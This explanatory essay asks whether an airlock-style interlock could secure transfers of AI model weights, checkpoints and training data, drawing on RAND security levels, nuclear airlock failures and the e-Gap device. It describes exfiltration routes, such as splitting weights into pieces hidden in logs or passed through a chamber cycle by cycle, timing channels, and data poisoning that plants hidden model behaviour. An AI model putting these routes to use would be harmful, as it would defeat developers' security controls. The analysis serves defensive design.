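# Interlocked Doors and AI Model Weights: Can an Airlock Rule Govern What Leaves a Secure Enclave?

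## Model weights, secure enclaves and why transfers are staged

An airlock is a chamber with two doors that are never open at the same time. It lets people enter and leave spacecraft and banks without directly connecting the inside to the outside. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem when they move their most valuable models from guarded machines to the machines that answer users' requests. No published proposal appears to apply the airlock rule to AI models by name, although engineers have built most of the parts it would need for other purposes. Whether the rule would help depends on what is moving, who might want to steal it and what separates the two sides.

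### Weights, checkpoints and training data

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all of its abilities come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the output. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres, that the weights are massive matrices stored mostly in data centres, though some developers still kept copies on researchers' laptops. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

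Open-weight models, which anyone may download, show roughly how large that file is. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes (1,560 gigabytes). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of weights. On the Chinese technology site IT之家, 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put its size at about 5.6 terabytes if each weight takes 16 bits and about 1.4 terabytes if each takes four. The size of the same model can therefore vary fourfold depending on how precisely its owner stores the weights, and the smaller version fits on a portable drive.

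A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training software saves partway through a run. Runs last for weeks or months and machines fail, so the software saves at intervals and restarts from the latest checkpoint after a crash. Checkpoints also serve as starting points for further training. The Japanese LLM-jp project trained two models on about 6.3 trillion tokens each, then used the resulting checkpoints to start a second phase on about 4.2 trillion tokens with more mathematics and code (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

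A checkpoint meant for resuming training is larger than the finished weights because it also holds the state of the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to adjust each weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights that take up 5.6 terabytes, storing each average in four bytes would add 22.4 terabytes, bringing the total to 28. A thief who only wanted to run the model could discard the optimiser state. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, but it will lack any safety training the developer adds at the end.

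Training data is the text, code and other material from which a model learns. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the Korean model of that name was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 50 terabytes, or less if the training repeated any passages. Training data is usually less exclusive than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, who can sell it again. Some developers still keep theirs secret. Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but NVIDIA notes on its site that Moonshot's documentation does not disclose the pretraining datasets.

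### Why a stolen copy is worth more than access

Customers use a model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's machines, so the developer can log or refuse a request, or close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm from cyber operations to fraud. The company disrupted the activity in each case, but these are only the cases it caught and chose to publish, so they don't show how much misuse it misses. It could act only because the requests came to its own service. A thief running a stolen copy on other hardware sends the developer no requests. As Thiergart noted, the thief can also remove the safety training, and the developer loses any say over who uses the model.

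Running a stolen model also costs far less than building one. Building a model takes computing power, data and research, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures date from 2024 and newer models differ, but the gap is so wide that the exact numbers hardly matter.

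Theft is also hard to undo. By RAND's count in 2024, a leading model had already leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice. Once a model is public, guarding any one copy no longer keeps its weights secret, so secure transfer matters for closed models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records, for example, that Moonshot put that model's weights on Hugging Face in November 2026.

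A copy of the weights is useless without machines to run it on, and 问舟 observed that even the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro is basically beyond a single consumer machine. That would stop a hobbyist but is unlikely to stop a government. Access to a model's answers also has some value to a thief, who can use them to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. Controls on moving weight files would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need the developer's weights.

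### From the training cluster to the serving sites

A model is trained on a cluster, thousands of connected AI chips in one or more data centres, and the cluster saves checkpoints to nearby storage. Researchers fine-tune the last checkpoint (train it further on a smaller set of examples), test it and drop the optimiser state. They often also reduce the precision of the weights to make the model cheaper to run. The resulting file goes to serving sites, the data centres that load the weights onto chips and answer requests.

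RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, deployment for the developer's own use, public deployment through a programming interface, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. In the last, the weights leave the developer's control entirely.

In general network security, an enclave is a set of machines that share one continuous security perimeter (Shirey, 2007, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*). For model weights, the enclave is the isolated set of machines on which the developer may hold and use the weights unencrypted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules that would confine all direct work on the most sensitive weights to such enclaves. The deployment environment is the set of machines that run a finished model for its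 users. Those machines must decrypt the weights to compute with them and must also take requests from outside, so the weights are less safe there than in the enclave. A developer still has to transfer them there to serve customers.

Sending finished weights to deployment is the most exposed transfer. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that build and run AI systems, describes deployment as the point where a model leaves controlled development and faces new security risks. It recommends encrypting the weights both in storage and in transit. Each serving site needs its own copy, so a single release can create many. Exploiting less secure extra copies is one of the 38 ways of stealing weights that RAND catalogued in 2024.

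Checkpoints move between training sites when a developer continues a run in another data centre or spreads one run over several. These files are bigger than the ones in a release and may have to move more often. Both sites are supposed to be secure, but the route between them may not be.

Data entering the enclave poses a different danger. An attacker who slips doctored material into the training data can damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it without stealing anything. RAND left such poisoning out of its 2024 catalogue because it seldom helps anyone steal weights. Thiergart treated sabotage of training data as a threat in its own right that was getting more attention. The enclave's controls therefore have to inspect incoming data, whatever they do about outgoing data.

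Lastly, test results, logs and the model's answers leave the enclave. Each item is tiny compared with the weights, but the flow is constant because research and service depend on it. An intruder inside the enclave could split the weights into pieces and hide them in that traffic.

### RAND's five Security Levels

How much protection these transfers need depends on who is trying to interfere with them. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 report, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and for each category defines a Security Level (SL), the protection a system needs against those attackers.

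| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
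| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND said a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, but it was less confident about SL5, where it asked only that someone "could plausibly" claim this. The experts largely agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels but differed widely on the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offered the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

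Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and has stricter rules on moving weights. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit and monitors the copies on its network. SL3 adds a restricted software interface that lets authorised staff work with the weights but makes them hard to copy. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, under transfer rules that would stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND made an exception to that isolation for production use, where weights are transferred to the customer-facing side. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

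Others have since used the scale. Thiergart and colleagues compare the SL5 attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports second-hand that reviews put both companies at or just below level three.

### Air gaps and staged transfers

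SL5's isolated network is an example of an air gap, the absence of any network connection between two systems. In Shirey's glossary, the two systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to another.

So the disk becomes the weak point, because it can bring malicious software in and take weights out. RAND lists attacks on air-gapped networks and the planting of portable devices among the methods it expects from capable attackers. Carrying disks is also slow and requires trusting whoever carries them.

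The developer could instead copy the weights directly from the enclave to the serving site over an encrypted link. Encryption would protect the weights from eavesdroppers, but an intruder already inside the serving site would have a live path to the enclave while the link was up.

In a staged transfer, the enclave writes the file to an intermediate store, a person or program checks it there, and the destination then collects it. This lets the developer confirm that the file is the one its staff approved and that the destination is fit to receive it. Incoming data can also wait in the store while someone inspects it.

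Staging alone doesn't specify when the store may connect to each side. If it stays connected to both, an intruder who takes over the store has a path into the enclave. The airlock rule would let the store connect to the enclave or to the outside, but never to both at once. Can such a rule make transfers of weights, checkpoints and training data safer, and against which of RAND's attackers?

Unlike the people and objects that airlocks normally handle, a file that goes through is still in the enclave afterward, and a copy stays in the store until somebody deletes it. A thief can also send a file through in pieces, a few at each opening, without both doors ever being open at once. Finally, a spacecraft airlock adjusts the air pressure in the chamber before the second door opens, and the designer of an airlock for files has to decide what should replace that step.

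## What two interlocked doors do in a building

### One cycle of a pressure airlock

Astronauts in US spacesuits usually leave the International Space Station through Quest, a module with two compartments and a hatch between them. NASA's *Quest Airlock* explains that they look after their suits in the first, the equipment lock, and go out through the second, the crew lock. The crew lock is the chamber, the space between the two doors. Its inner hatch leads to the station and its outer hatch to space.

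At the start of a spacewalk, the outer hatch is shut and the crew lock holds air at the station's pressure. The astronauts enter and close the inner hatch behind them. A pump recovers most of the air from the crew lock, and a valve lets the rest out into space. Once the pressure inside matches the vacuum outside, the astronauts open the outer hatch and leave. To return, they close the outer hatch, let air in until the pressure matches the station's, and open the inner hatch. Each one-way passage is a cycle in which the first door opens and closes, the chamber's condition changes, and the second door opens and closes.

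The middle step is equalisation, which means bringing the chamber or its contents to the condition of the side about to be opened. With air pressure, this step can't be skipped safely. *Airlocks and Suitports*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, gives 35 inches (89 centimetres) as the minimum width of a hatch for a suited astronaut. With sea-level pressure on one side and a vacuum on the other, the air pushes on a hatch that size with a force equal to the weight of more than six tonnes.

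NASA's *Vehicle Hatches* (2023) describes how the crew open a hatch on the station. They look through its window for hazards, then open a small valve by hand to let air flow across until the pressures match. Once they have confirmed that the pressures are equal, they engage a crank, unlatch the hatch and swing it open. NASA requires a gauge that people can read from both sides and a way to equalise the pressure from either side, with or without a spacesuit. The crew can also use the valve to sample the air beyond the hatch before opening it.

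If someone left the inner valve open while the outer hatch was open, the station would slowly lose its air. The exclusion rule therefore has to cover every opening, including valves, so that the chamber is never open to both sides at once. An interlock is a mechanism that enforces this rule by preventing one door from opening while the other is open. Sometimes air pressure alone enforces it. On the Space Shuttle, cabin air pressed the airlock's inner hatch into its frame whenever the chamber was empty of air, so nobody could have opened it.

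### Four functions under one name

The word "airlock" runs together four functions, and a design can have some of them without the others.

Exclusion means that there is never a straight path from one side to the other, but it does not restrict what passes through over several steps. For example, everyone can get through a revolving door even though there is never a straight path through it.

Holding means keeping a person or object in the chamber long enough for someone to check it. Both doors must stay shut during the check, which the exclusion rule permits but does not require. The check must also determine whether the second door opens, because holding a person achieves nothing if the door always opens afterward.

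Unlike a check, equalisation changes the chamber or the cargo. The crew can read a gauge to see whether the pressures match, but they need the pump and valves to equalise them.

Interlocked doors limit how much can escape in each cycle. The crew lock has a volume of 5.6 cubic metres, which holds a little under 7 kilograms of air at sea-level pressure. If the astronauts vented that air, they would lose only that much, however long the outer hatch stayed open. The pump reduces the loss to about one pound (0.45 kilograms) per cycle by the University of Maryland's figures, or roughly 7% of the chamber's air.

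Engineers planning Space Station Freedom, an earlier design that NASA never built in that form, worked to a similar target. *Space Station Freedom Airlock Depress/Repress System Design and Performance* records that they had to recover 90% of the airlock's gas before venting the rest to space, and finish emptying the airlock within 10 minutes. They expected 52 spacewalks a year, which would lose 52 pounds of air at one pound each. The limit applies to a single cycle, so the total loss still grows with the number of cycles.

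### Installations that use only some of the functions

A security vestibule, also known as a mantrap, is a small space with two sets of doors at the entrance to a bank or data centre. The first set must close before the second opens. A guard or a machine checks the visitor in between, often by different means at each door, such as a key at the first and a personal identification number at the second. Some vestibules have metal detectors, and in a manually operated one a guard can lock both doors to detain a suspect. The vestibule therefore provides exclusion and holding, but not equalisation, because passing through it does not change the visitor's condition.

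Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes often have a steriliser built into the wall, with one door on the laboratory side and another on the clean side. Staff load waste from the laboratory, shut the door and run hot pressurised steam through the chamber. The controls release the clean-side door only after the steam has stayed at the required temperature for the required time. This kind of equalisation works by treating the cargo until it is as harmless as the corridor outside. Staff don't need to inspect each bag for microbes, because the treatment is meant to kill any that are there.

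Factories use a double dump valve to empty chunky or fibrous material from a container whose pressure differs from the pressure outside. The valve has two flaps, one above the other. The top flap opens, drops the material onto the bottom flap and closes, and then the bottom flap opens to let the material out. This cycle repeats continuously. The valve is meant to limit gas loss while letting all the material through, and it loses only a little gas each cycle. In the cheapest version, the weight of the material pushes each flap open against a counterweight, and nothing else coordinates the two. Designs in which one motor-driven cam opens both flaps in turn are generally more reliable.

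On a submarine, six to eight people at a time can climb into an escape trunk, a compartment with a lower hatch to the submarine and an upper one to the sea. They shut the lower hatch and flood the compartment, which compresses the air inside until its pressure equals that of the sea. Until then, the water outside holds the upper hatch too firmly for anyone in the trunk to push it open, so the trunk needs no sensor to enforce equalisation. After the last person has left and closed the upper hatch, the crew below drain the compartment, and as the pressure inside falls, the sea forces the hatch firmly shut again.

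### One key for two locks

Trapped-key interlocking enforces a sequence of actions using only locks and a key. The French inventor Paul Bouré devised an early form in 1893 for railway safety, and industry now uses the method widely. In an electric kiln, for example, the power switch traps the key while the power is on. A worker has to switch the kiln off to free the key, and needs the key to open the door. The door's lock then traps the key until the door is shut and locked again, so nobody can restore the power while the door is open.

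The same method works for a chamber with two doors. One key fits both locks, and there is no copy. Each lock releases the key only when its door is shut and bolted, so a worker who has opened the inner door must shut and bolt it before taking the key to the outer door. Since the key can be in only one lock at a time, at most one door can be open. Some locks also hold the key until a timer has run out or a machine has stopped turning, so they can require a change in conditions as well as an order of opening.

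This works only if there is no duplicate key. A worker with a second key could open both doors, and neither lock would register anything wrong. Operators therefore control spares closely, for instance by keeping the only duplicate at another site or ordering a replacement from the manufacturer. Cryptographic keys are much harder to control because software can copy them.

### How interlocks fail

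Nuclear power plants have an unusually detailed public record of interlock failures because US operators must report many of them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A reactor sits inside a containment, a sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, and workers enter through air locks. The NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.6.2, Containment Air Locks* (2014), which covers operating rules for one reactor design, describes each air lock as a cylinder 10 feet across with an interlocked door at each end. Either door can withstand the highest pressure the designers expect in an accident, so one closed door is enough.

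Under these rules, staff must test every 24 months that only one door can open at a time. The NRC considers this frequent enough because the interlock is purely mechanical and usually passes the test. Procedures also require workers to open one door at a time, so the interlock seldom has to stop anyone. If the interlock breaks, staff must confirm within an hour that a working door is closed and lock that door within 24 hours. People may still pass through if someone stands at the air lock to make sure only one door opens at a time. When the reactor is shut down and the containment is not needed, the operator may disable the interlock and leave both doors open.

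Many interlock failures have had ordinary mechanical causes. The NRC's *LER 79-004/03L-0* (1979) records that both doors of a containment air lock opened on 6 February 1979 because the interlock cable was too loose. At the Cook plant in Michigan, a test in August 1981 found an interlock that had stopped working because its cable was out of adjustment. The NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1981) on that failure lists six similar events since 1978.

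Some reactors also have a secondary containment, a building around the first that catches leaks. Fans keep its air pressure slightly below the pressure outdoors, so air leaks inward. Workers enter it through paired doors as well. At the LaSalle plant in Illinois, both doors of an entrance were open at the same time on five occasions in under 20 months, according to Exelon Generation's *Secondary Containment Inoperable Due to Interlock Doors Open* (2014).

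| Date | Time both doors were open | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2012 | About 10 seconds | Two loose screws on the bracket of the electric lock |
| 28 February 2013 | About 10 seconds | Loose fasteners, so that the bolt missed its catch |
| 22 October 2013 | About 10 seconds | The same fault on the same door |
| 18 February 2014 | About 3 seconds | Worn door closer and frame seal |
| 30 April 2014 | About 5 seconds | A bolt came out and part of the magnetic lock fell to the floor |

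Exelon had installed the magnetic lock in February 2014 to stop these failures. It lasted 12 weeks because the installer had neither tightened the single mounting bolt properly nor used thread-locking adhesive.

*When Open Door Policies at Nuclear Plants Go Awry* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes such incidents at five plants, including LaSalle, drawn from about a year of reports. At Quad Cities, a bent locking bolt defeated the interlock. At Duane Arnold, a magnet on one door was so strong that the circuit registered the other door as closed when it was open. Workers at Dresden opened and closed the faulty doors about 300 times in the 24 hours after the incident but could not reproduce the problem. At Limerick, the doors involved had only red and green lights, and workers opened the second door although the light was red. The number of reports had risen that year, but Lochbaum could not tell whether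 the doors had become less reliable or the plants more attentive. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 22, 2015* (2015) describes another case three months after that survey.

People can also get around a working interlock. According to an NRC inspection report, a worker entered a containment in 1989 without fully closing the inner door. The interlock blocked the outer door's electric opener, but staff opened that door by hand and found the inner one about eight inches ajar. Such mistakes go back at least to September 1977, when both doors of an emergency hatch were open. The NRC's *RO 77-23/1T* (1977) lists the cause as personnel error.

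An interlock also doesn't close a door that someone has left open. In June 1982, operators at Cook found an outer door that had been open for possibly more than 12 hours, even though the interlock was working. According to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1982) on the incident, a guard and an operator had seen the open door more than five hours earlier. The operator had taken a maintenance tag on a nearby gate to mean that someone was working on the seals.

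A closed door does not always seal. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina in February 1990, the inner door had shifted by about an eighth of an inch and leaked when shut. *Licensee Event Report 90-004-00* (Crook and Morgan, 1990) explained that workers had to open the outer door to repair the inner one while the reactor was licensed to run at full power. This met the rule against opening both doors at once, but neither door was sealing properly.

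None of these openings appears to have released a dangerous amount of radioactive material. Exelon calculated that having both doors open for 30 seconds during a severe accident would raise the potential radiation dose by only about 3.85%. In September 2017 the NRC approved a rule change that allows brief, accidental openings of both doors in a secondary containment as people come and go. The NRC's *Final Model Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* explains that the accident analysis already assumes air escapes unfiltered for about the first 10 minutes, until the fans have restored the lower pressure, so a few extra seconds make no difference to the result. This allowance depends on air leaking slowly and on fans that can reverse the flow, and neither condition holds for data on a fast network link.

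### Emergency overrides and fire exits

Interlocked doors can trap people, so most of them need an override. At the Perry plant on 26 August 1988, a chemistry technician entered the containment through the lower air lock while the reactor was at full power. About half an hour later, that air lock's outer door jammed. The upper air lock's outer door was already out of service, and staff expected its repair to take another 20 hours. The rules required them to keep the upper air lock's inner door locked as its only working barrier. After consulting the NRC's resident inspector, the staff invoked a regulation that lets operators depart from the rules in an emergency. They unlocked the inner door at 3:13 a.m. and had locked it again by 3:16. Perry Nuclear Power Plant's *Failure of Ball Valve and Door Seal* (1988) traces the jam to a valve that had been through about 40,000 cycles, although the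 supplier recommended maintenance every 5,000.

Electronic locks can trap people when they fail. When a pipe burst at the Surry plant, steam and water disabled a card reader about 50 feet away. Key cards stopped opening doors, and one operator was briefly stuck in a stairway. The plant later installed override switches. The NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety* notes that nearly all plants had mechanical keys that could override the electronic locks, and that the one exception had locks that opened when they failed. NRC rules require access systems to let authorised people in and out quickly in an emergency. Emergency exits must have alarms as well as locks, so that security staff know when someone uses them.

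Fire-safety rules set a similar limit on holding people. An automatic security vestibule must let them leave the space between the doors, though it may still refuse them entry to the secure area. The designer has to choose whether the doors fail open or shut, and either choice can have serious consequences. In the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, rising pressure sealed the hatch so tightly that the three astronauts could not open it, and they died. On a 1996 Space Shuttle flight, a loose screw jammed the outer airlock hatch. The crew stayed safe inside but had to cancel two spacewalks. A chamber for files holds no people, so it can stay shut when it fails, unless its owner urgently needs to move the files.

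The four functions make different demands on the physical world:

| Function | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Prevents a straight path between the two sides | Doors that seal, no other route around them, and a sensor, linkage or single key that reflects their true position |
| Holding | Keeps the cargo between closed doors during a check | Cargo that is in only one place at a time and cannot leave until a door opens |
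| Equalisation | Brings the chamber or cargo to the condition of the next side | A condition that someone can measure, such as pressure or sterility, and a process that changes it |
| Bound on loss | Limits what can escape in one cycle | A chamber of fixed size, contents that run out as they escape, and a count of the cycles |

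## Data switches that never connect both networks at once

Around 2000 the Israeli company Whale Communications was selling a network device, the e-Gap, that applied the exclusion rule to data. It had two ordinary computers, or hosts, one connected to the internet and the other to a company's internal network. Between them were a memory bank, which served as the airlock's chamber, and an analogue switch, which served as the interlock by connecting the memory bank's wires to one host or the other. According to *Air Gaps in E-Commerce* (Edwards, 2001), the switch moved back and forth continually and never connected the memory to both hosts at once.

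Whale was selling to companies that, like AI developers, had to let strangers on the internet use a service that depended on data the companies had to protect. Edwards, writing shortly after an intruder had downloaded about 60,000 credit card numbers from CreditCards.com, thought the e-Gap showed promise against such break-ins.

### One request through the e-Gap

Computers on the internet communicate using TCP/IP, a set of rules (protocols) for splitting data into packets, addressing them and tracking each connection. A simple firewall blocks some packets, but those it allows still form a continuous connection between the two sides. Whale's design ended the connection at the external host.

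*Disconnect from the Internet* (Gennuso, 2001) traces a request through the device, relying heavily on Whale's own documents. A customer asks for a web page, and the external host responds as if it were the company's web server. It removes the TCP headers, which hold the details of the connection, and writes only the content of the request to the memory bank. The switch then disconnects the external host and connects the internal one, which reads the content and checks it against filters. If the request passes, the internal host adds its own headers and sends it to the real web server. The page returns by the same steps in reverse.

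Baron (2000), *Air Gap info from Whale's founder*, a mailing list post, explains the reasons for this layout. The memory bank exchanged data with each host through SCSI, a standard for attaching disks and other devices. It had no operating system or network address, and nobody could reprogram it. The internal host stored the addresses of the real servers and the private keys for decrypting customers' messages. An intruder who took over the external host would find no keys there and could not choose where on the internal network to send anything.

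Most of the filters examined incoming data. An engineer could list the web addresses that a site used and set the internal host to refuse all others. Gennuso noted that this would stop Code Red, a worm that spread through malformed addresses. For files, the rules could check the name, type and date and call antivirus software. The internal host then copied the file onward, discarded it, or held it until an engineer approved it. By holding files for approval, the software performed the holding function of an airlock.

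One filter replaced the real server's name in each outgoing page with the external host's. A thief who tricked the website into listing its card numbers would have received them through the switch like any other reply, unless someone had written a rule to block them.

Gennuso also found weaknesses in the hosts. Both ran Microsoft Windows, and the internal host also had to run Microsoft's web server, whose default installation had known security holes. About 60 connections to the remote-monitoring port were enough to stop all traffic.

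### The Firewall Wizards dispute

Security engineers argued about the e-Gap on the Firewall Wizards mailing list in the autumn of 2000 and again in January 2001. Whale called the device an air gap. Crispin Cowan, a research scientist at a company that sold a hardened version of Linux, objected in *Re: Air Gap vs. firewall* (2000) that no data gets through a real air gap. He compared the e-Gap to an application proxy, a type of firewall that reassembles each message and passes on only its content. Cowan thought that putting a disk between the two halves of a proxy added delay and expense but almost no security, though he admitted that he had only browsed Whale's website.

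Reiner, who had worked with an e-Gap, agreed in Reiner (2000), *re: Air Gap technology*, that it did the same job as a proxy, but saw a difference in how the two could fail. A bug or an administrator's mistake can turn a proxy into a bridge that passes packets straight through. A memory bank is very unlikely to fail that way because it was not built to carry packets. Reiner called this a difference in assurance, the degree of confidence that a protection will keep working. Rick Smith, whose employer made a competing firewall, replied in Smith (2000), *Re: Air Gap technology*, that a conventional operating system on any part of the device would remove much of that assurance. Gennuso's account shows that both hosts had one. Reiner's argument still holds for packets passing straight through, but it doesn't cover an attack hidden in the content, which the internal host has to read.

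Baron had conceded that any channel that carries bits can carry hidden traffic, whatever the medium. The switch was "a means to achieve our goal" of keeping the security rules and keys on a machine that outsiders could not reach. Whale needed a fast link between the hosts, but fast protocols such as SCSI are complex enough to contain flaws. An intruder on the external host might exploit one to attack the internal host. Whale therefore broke the SCSI connection in the middle, so that such an attack would reach only the memory bank.

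The argument resumed in a thread called *Air gap technologies*. Avi Rubin, a researcher at AT&T with no stake in Whale, had visited the company and seen a demonstration. In the account that Gishri (2001) quoted, Rubin attributed much of the product's value to two features that would still work if a wire replaced the switch. One was a tool for defining legal input to each web page, which helped administrators get the rules right. The other was separation into two servers, which kept outsiders from addressing the internal one directly. Rubin also thought Whale would be more credible if it published the technical details at a refereed security conference. Two days later Rubin (2001) called the switch "a nice gimmick" and would have liked the product almost as much without it.

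A participant using the name Aleph One went further, claiming that two hosts joined by a simple serial cable would have exactly the same security properties. Baron (2001) quoted and disputed this. Wagner (2001) also asked what was wrong with a serial cable, and thought an attack on the internal host's SCSI software was an unlikely way for a firewall to fail. Baron answered that a serial cable carried only 115.2 kilobits a second, too little for many online businesses, and that the memory device reset itself before each session with the internal host. The reset can't have erased the stored request, or the product would not have worked. Aleph One had already pointed out that the switch copied data without analysing it, so security depended on the software on the two hosts.

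Avolio (2001), who disclosed past paid consulting for Whale, defended the name and later argued that a cut cable surely differs from a connected one, asking whether the critics would put a live wire in their mouths if told it was very long. Cowan (2001) replied that current flows only while a cable is connected at both ends, whereas data can enter the switch, be stored and leave later, making it "more like a data capacitor than an air gap".

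The comparison is a good one because electronic engineers switch capacitors back and forth between two circuits, and this carries a steady average current even though the capacitor never touches both at once.

By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Cowan thought the e-Gap was a reasonable design for a proxy firewall but objected to how Whale described it. Aleph One (2001) called such products good but misnamed, and suspected that Whale had chosen a physical switch to justify the name. Schneier (2001), in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, agreed that the device made the internal server safer, because an intruder on the external server could not open a TCP/IP connection to it. But the intruder could still send the internal server requests as an ordinary customer and exploit any flaw in how it handled them. For Schneier, the point of an air gap is that somebody has to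 carry the data across, whereas the e-Gap's switch ran automatically all the time.

The product's later history supports the critics, though it proves little about security. Microsoft (2006) announced in July that it had completed its purchase of Whale. The next version ran both halves of the gateway on one server. CRN's *Microsoft Touts First Fruits Of Whale Deal* quotes a product manager who said that Microsoft's firewall software was "taking the place of the e-Gap switch component". Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ships Intelligent Apps Gateway 2007* (2007) says the reason was to provide similar isolation without the expense of two servers. Microsoft evidently thought the switch was not worth its cost, but neither article mentions a test of how well the software replaced it.

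### Wipe or leak

Cowan's point applies to every chamber that holds data, and a short proof shows why. Let a(t) be 1 when the chamber is connected to the enclave at time t and 0 when it is not. Let b(t) be the same for the outside. The exclusion rule is then:

a(t) × b(t) = 0 for every time t

Suppose someone in the enclave puts contents x in the chamber and the inner door closes. Before the outer door opens, a program may delete the contents, alter them, check them or leave them alone. Someone outside can then read only the result, f(x).

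If f(x) is the same for every x, as when the program overwrites the whole chamber with zeros, the outside reads the same thing whatever the enclave wrote, so no information crosses.

Otherwise, at least two different contents give different results. A thief inside the enclave can write one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and an accomplice outside can read one bit per cycle. A file of N bits then needs at most N cycles. More generally, if f can produce M different results, each cycle can carry log₂ M bits. If the program doesn't change the contents, a chamber that holds C bits can carry C bits per cycle, and a larger file can cross in pieces.

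The exclusion rule keeps both doors from being open at once, but the filter, f, determines what gets through. The fewer different contents f allows, the less a thief can send. If f passes either one approved file or nothing, M is 2, and a thief can add at most one bit per cycle to what the developer meant to send. If f accepts any file with a picture's extension, M is enormous, and the thief can give a piece of the weights that extension and send it.

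The proof assumes that the chamber is the only link and that timing reveals nothing to the outside. If the thief can choose when the door opens, they can send a message through the length of the wait, even when the chamber is empty. Opening the doors on a fixed timetable removes that signal.

Complete wiping is useful where nothing is supposed to cross. One example is *periods processing*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as using one system to handle information of different sensitivities at different times, with operators purging it between uses. A computer might process secret files in the morning and public ones in the afternoon.

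A program can also make a chamber one-way by erasing it each time the outside network finishes reading, before the enclave reconnects. Files can then go out, but nothing can come in. The e-Gap could not do this in normal use because its customers needed replies.

### Flow through a named intermediary

The airlock rule is meant to make every file pass through a check. Computer scientists state this requirement precisely by starting from noninterference, which *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) defines for "domains", the separate parts of a system. One domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. The test is whether deleting all of the first domain's actions from the record of events would change what the second sees.

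This is too strict for an enclave that releases models, because the deployment side would have to see the same thing whether or not the enclave had ever trained a model. The developer wants a policy with three domains, in which the enclave may influence the checker and the checker may influence deployment, but the enclave may not influence deployment directly. Such a policy is called intransitive because allowing the two steps does not allow the direct one.

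Haigh and Young (1987) developed a definition for such cases in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT*, while helping design a high-security computer at Honeywell. In Rushby's account, the new test deletes an action by the enclave only if no action by the checker follows it. Suppose the enclave writes file 1, the checker approves it, the enclave writes file 2, and deployment then reads the chamber. The test keeps the first write because the checker acted after it. It deletes the second, so deployment must read what it would have read if nobody had written file 2.

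A bare memory bank fails this test, since deployment would read file 2. Rushby also proved that a system meets the definition if, wherever one domain can alter a storage location that another can observe, the policy permits a direct flow from the first to the second. The proof assumes that the system controls reading and writing correctly. The condition applies even if the domains take turns using the location. To rely on this condition, a developer has to give the checker two stores, one that the enclave writes and the checker reads, and another that the checker writes and deployment reads.

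The e-Gap satisfies the definition if the switch itself counts as the intermediary. Every flip is then an action by the switch, and everything written before a flip may cross, even though nobody has checked it. Rushby's own example, a device that encrypts network traffic, has the same limit. Message bodies may leave only through the encryption unit and headers only through a bypass, and Rushby treated specifying what those two parts must do as a separate problem. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) likewise describes such policies as expressing only the structure of the flows, on the assumption that the trusted parts work as intended. The theory can show that no data gets around the filter, but not that the filter blocks what it should.

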